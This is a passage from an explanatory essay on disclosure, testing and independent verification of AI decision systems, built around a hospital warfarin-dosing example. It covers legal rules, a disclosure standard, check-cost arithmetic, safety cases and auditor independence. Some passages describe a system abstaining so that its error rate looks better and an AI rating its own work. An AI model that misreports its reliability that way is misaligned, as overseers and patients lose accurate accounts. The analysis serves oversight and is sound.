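The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A bank that asked a language model why the model had refused a loan, then passed on the reply, would not meet this requirement unless it had other evidence that the reply was true. The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote worry that such explanations don't expose faulty records, but the duty to disclose which data the agency used partly addresses this.

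In an earlier ruling, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score, if the lender relies so heavily on the score that a low one nearly always leads to a refusal. The case did not concern medicine, but a court might reason in the same way about a hospital whose pharmacists sign almost everything a system proposes, and find that their signatures do not take the decisions outside Article 22.

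Neither GDPR right requires anyone to disclose how often the system is wrong. The Austrian customer can find out how the agency reached her score, but not how many people with scores like hers go on to pay their bills.

### What other rules and standards require

In the United States, a developer who gives clinicians a basis they can review may avoid having to prove a record to the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Under a law of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

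1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals, who include pharmacists.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

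The law firm Frier Levitt reports that, for the last condition, the FDA recommends stating in plain language the intended use, the patients, the required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the software should also show facts about the patient and what is unknown. The FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, since a nurse with thirty seconds cannot review much. Developers have found the condition hard to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosures in the 2022 version as virtually impossible, partly because it was unclear how to let a clinician review an output without revealing commercial secrets.

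The exemption makes sense if professionals who can review a recommendation do so and catch its errors. The experiments on overreliance give little reason to assume they do. The exemption's condition also concerns what the developer intends, so it doesn't account for a hospital that gives its pharmacist four minutes to check a dose. She may clearly understand the reasons for a recommendation but have no evidence of how often the system is wrong.

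Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a broader view of what people may want to know. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

- Rationale covers the reasons for a decision.
- Responsibility covers who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data covers what information went into the decision.
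- Fairness covers the steps taken against bias and whether this person received equal treatment.
- Safety and performance covers accuracy, reliability and security.
- Impact covers effects on the person and on society.

Each type of explanation can concern the process, such as how an organisation tested its system, or the outcome in one case. For the patient's daughter, an outcome explanation would be that her mother's dose went down because of an antibiotic. A process explanation would describe the trial the hospital ran before using the system. The ICO lets organisations choose which types to give, depending on the decision and the listener, so an organisation with a poor record could emphasise its reasons.

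The US standards agency NIST published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The last principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions its makers designed it for and only when it is confident enough in its output. In NIST's example, a bird-identification program given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird instead of naming the most likely species.

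Knowing the system's knowledge limits would be very useful to the pharmacist, but those limits are self-reported. The hospital could test whether the report is accurate by removing the kidney result from 100 charts that need one and counting how often the system proposes a dose anyway. NIST's principles don't set a pass mark for such a test.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, makes transparency easier to write into a contract. It sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At a middle level, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief answer. At a higher level, the user can ask what it would do in a situation she describes. A hospital could require that higher level for pharmacists and a detailed recording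 of events for investigators. But a system could reach the top level for users and still get half its doses wrong, because the levels measure only what people can find out about the system.

| Rule or standard | Reasons or record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Mostly a record, with some help in interpreting outputs | The supplier for most listed uses, an approved outside body for many medical devices |
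| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | National authorities and courts, usually after a complaint |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Reasons | Data protection authorities and courts |
| FDA's condition on independent review | Reasons, with a summary of validation | The developer, unless the FDA disagrees |
| ICO's six types | Both | The organisation itself, while the ICO enforces the law behind them |
| NIST's four principles | Reasons and limits | Nobody in particular |
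| IEEE 7001 | Mostly reasons and logs, with test evidence for certifiers | Whoever the buyer or certifier appoints |

### A standard that combines the four views

None of these rules covers everything the four views require. The standard below combines those views and has no legal force. The examples are invented.

| About | What to disclose or provide | Example for warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Scope of use | Adults with a target INR of 2 to 3, but not patients with kidney failure |
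| The system | Independently tested error rate, with its interval | 30 wrong doses in 3,000, or 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.4% |
| The system | Known failures | Doses are sometimes too low for patients on the surgical ward |
| The system | Retesting after each update | The hospital ran version 4.2 on its old test cases and 300 new ones before using it |
| The case | Confidence scored against outcomes | "98%", with the share of past doses marked 98% that proved right |
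| The case | Checkable grounds | Links to the antibiotic on the chart and to INR results in similar patients |
| The case | A way to abstain | No proposal, because the kidney result is nine days old |
| The signer | Records | The version, inputs, proposal and her decision, kept for as long as a patient could sue |
| The signer | Time | No more than 40 doses a day |
| The signer | Power to refuse | Rejecting a dose is as quick as approving it, and a named manager can suspend the system |

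London, Durán and Jongsma would care most about the rows on the system. Fok and Weld's view requires the checkable grounds, and the sceptics would insist on the rows about the signer. When a decision goes against someone, such as a bank refusing a loan, Vredenburgh and Lazar would also want the bank to disclose the rules it applied and who chose them. The bank should also have tested whether the reasons it gives produced the refusal, by changing the stated facts.

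More detail about individual cases can't make up for a missing record of the system's reliability, and an existing record can no longer be relied on if the supplier changes its model without telling the hospital.

Of all the disclosures, a supplier has most reason to shorten the list of known failures, as the Post Office's silence about Horizon's bugs suggests. A contract could require the supplier to tell every hospital within a few days about any serious fault that one of them reports, even if the supplier has not yet confirmed it.

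Abstaining can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose one system proposes all 10,000 doses and gets 100 wrong. Another proposes only the 8,000 easiest, gets 4 of those wrong, and leaves the pharmacist to work out the rest. If she gets 5% of those 2,000 difficult doses wrong, patients receive 104 wrong doses in total. The second system has an error rate of 0.05% on the doses it proposes, compared with 1% for the first, yet patients are slightly worse off. A supplier should therefore disclose how often its system abstains, and the hospital should measure how often its staff get the remaining doses wrong.

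### When a check is worth its cost

Even with all this information, the hospital has to decide which doses a person will check. Suppose a check costs k, an error costs L, and a check catches a share c of errors. If the chance that a dose is wrong is p, checking it prevents harm worth p × c × L on average, so the check pays when

p × c × L > k, or p > k ÷ (c × L).

A twelve-minute check by a pharmacist paid $50 an hour costs $10. If a wrong dose does $20,000 of harm on average and checks catch half of the errors, checking a dose is worth the cost when p, the probability that the dose is wrong, is greater than 10 ÷ (0.5 × 20,000), or 1 in 1,000.

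A dosing system that gets 1 dose in 100 wrong is ten times over that threshold. Checking all 10,000 doses would cost $100,000 and prevent 50 errors worth $1 million. But if the system's stated confidence separates right doses from wrong ones well, the hospital can do better than treating every dose alike:

| Doses | Wrong | Cost of checking them all | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with low confidence | 96 | $20,000 | $960,000 |
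| 8,000 with high confidence | 4 | $80,000 | $40,000 |

By this calculation the hospital should delegate the 8,000, since checking them costs twice as much as it saves. The pharmacist could then spend an hour instead of twelve minutes on each of the others. If that raised the share of errors she catches from 50% to 90%, she would stop about 86 wrong doses a year instead of 50, in the same total hours.

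Showing that the 8,000 cases are safe to delegate is much harder than doing this sum. The hospital needs evidence, at the usual 95% confidence, that their error rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 high-confidence cases would provide that evidence only if it found no errors. The true rate in this example is 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, yet such a test would find no errors only 22% of the time. To have an even chance of showing that the rate is below the threshold, the hospital would need about 9,200 cases, which is more than a year's supply.

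After delegating, it could have her check a random 400 of the 8,000 each year for $4,000. If an update raised their error rate tenfold, she would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one error in that sample. The check would provide a useful warning, but it is too weak to replace testing each update before it reaches patients.

The formula also leaves out the right doses that she spoils. If she wrongly changes a share s of them, and a spoiled dose costs as much as any other error, the threshold becomes

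p > (k ÷ L + s) ÷ (c + s).

If a reviewer changes just one correct dose in 1,000 to a wrong one, the threshold triples, from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000. The reviewer in the previous section's example does this to 3% of correct doses, which raises the threshold to nearly 6%, so she should leave most of this system's doses alone.

The hospital pays for the check, but the patient suffers the bleed. If the hospital counted only the $2,000 it expected to pay in compensation for an average error, its threshold for checking would be 1 in 100, and it might stop checking a system that does $2 million of harm a year. The hospital should therefore also disclose the value it puts on an error, so that patients and the public can dispute it.

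### Harms that cannot be undone

An average cost of $20,000 per wrong dose could mean that each one does $20,000 of harm, or that 49 in 50 do none and the other causes a fatal bleed that the hospital values at $1 million. With 100 wrong doses a year, the second pattern means two deaths. Most warfarin errors can be corrected, because the next blood test shows that the INR is out of range and the pharmacist adjusts the dose. A death cannot be corrected, and paying the family does not restore what the patient lost.

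Averages also don't show how harm is spread over time. Suppose one system causes two deaths every year. Another usually causes none, but each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a bad update multiplies every dose by ten and kills 200 patients before anyone stops it. Both cause two deaths a year on average. After ten years, the second system has a 90% chance of a perfect record, and a hospital that compared the two records would then choose it. Over 50 years, the chance of the disaster is about 39%.

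If such a disaster would close the hospital, the average is misleading in another way. It overstates the system's value by including the money and lives the system would save in later years, when the hospital would no longer be open.

If the formula puts the cost of an error at $20 million, the threshold falls to 1 in a million. Testing could not establish an error rate nearly that low, so the hospital would have to check every dose, and checks that catch half of the errors only halve the risk. Raising the cost of an error in the formula therefore gives only partial protection, and for the worst harms the hospital would do better to limit the damage a mistake can do. It could cap the dose in separate code, let the system change a dose by only 1 mg before the next blood test, and try each update on one ward first. The hospital could then find and correct some errors that would otherwise cause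 irreversible harm.

For high-stakes decisions, the disclosure should also include the worst plausible outcome, how many people a single fault could affect, and how quickly someone would notice the fault and be able to stop it. Without this information, a low average error rate is not enough to justify delegating the decision.

### Who should vouch for the claims

The pharmacist can't verify most of this herself. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts establish a model's reliability by documenting, testing, auditing and monitoring it, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done this properly. People rely on science in a similar way. The arrangement depends on experts who are free to give an unwelcome answer.

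A figure from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows the difficulty. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

Suppose the true share in August was 10%, and the rating model recognised 90% of the work that Claude led but also wrongly counted 19% of the rest. The measured share would then be 26%. The low figure for February is some evidence against this, because the same error rate would have produced a figure far above 1%, but only if the rater and the kind of work stayed much the same. Outsiders could settle this by having people rate a random sample, if Anthropic let them choose the tasks and see the underlying work. About 300 tasks would be enough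 to estimate a share of 26% to within five percentage points.

Readers cannot tell a correct rating from a mistaken one when the same company supplies the work, the rater and the result. This is true even if the company had no wish to mislead anyone. It isn't obvious whether a high figure would benefit the company, since it may impress investors and alarm regulators. A hospital that let its dosing system rate its own doses would have the same problem.

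Such evidence can be organised as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long used them. For the dosing system, the main claim might be that patients will have serious bleeds no more often than under ordinary dosing. Supporting claims would be that the system errs on fewer than 1 dose in 100, that separate software blocks any dose above 10 mg, and that the hospital can suspend the system within an hour. Each claim would be listed with its evidence, so readers could see which depend on tests by outsiders and which depend only on the system's reports about itself.

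*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make about a very capable AI system into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that AI advisers that have proved credible judge it to be safe. The fourth kind could become circular, as with Anthropic's rater, unless people had independently established the advisers' credibility.

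A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser was involved but did not check the work properly. Independent review is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the reviewer had the time, the access and a reason to look for faults.

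How auditors are chosen and paid can affect whether they report truthfully. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Factory emissions are easier to measure than AI systems, but an auditor picked by an AI supplier has the same temptation to report falsely in its client's favor.

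Illinois law provides for outside audits of AI developers from 2028. Because the duty is legal, a company cannot drop it when an audit becomes inconvenient. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether the auditors can run their own tests or only confirm that the company followed its written procedures. An auditor who checks only procedures could pass a developer that carefully documents a poor test.

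Evaluators who work inside a company could see more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to this regardless of what others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine models before release, track changes as they happen, and ask engineers about results that look too good. They could also choose the sample of tasks needed to check a figure like Anthropic's 26%.

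Both commitments are voluntary. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share its assumptions, and those who need the company's permission to keep working there may hesitate to publish bad news. Their contracts would have to protect them from dismissal over their findings and let them report serious problems without the company's approval. The public would also need to know what the evaluators requested but did not receive.

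Evaluators at an AI company may establish that a language model rarely invents facts, but they can't vouch for a dosing system built on it at a particular hospital. The dosing supplier may add its own instructions and software, and the hospital has its own patients and records. The supplier needs an outside test of the finished product, and the hospital needs a silent trial on its own wards, judged by experts whose pay does not depend on whether the hospital buys the system.
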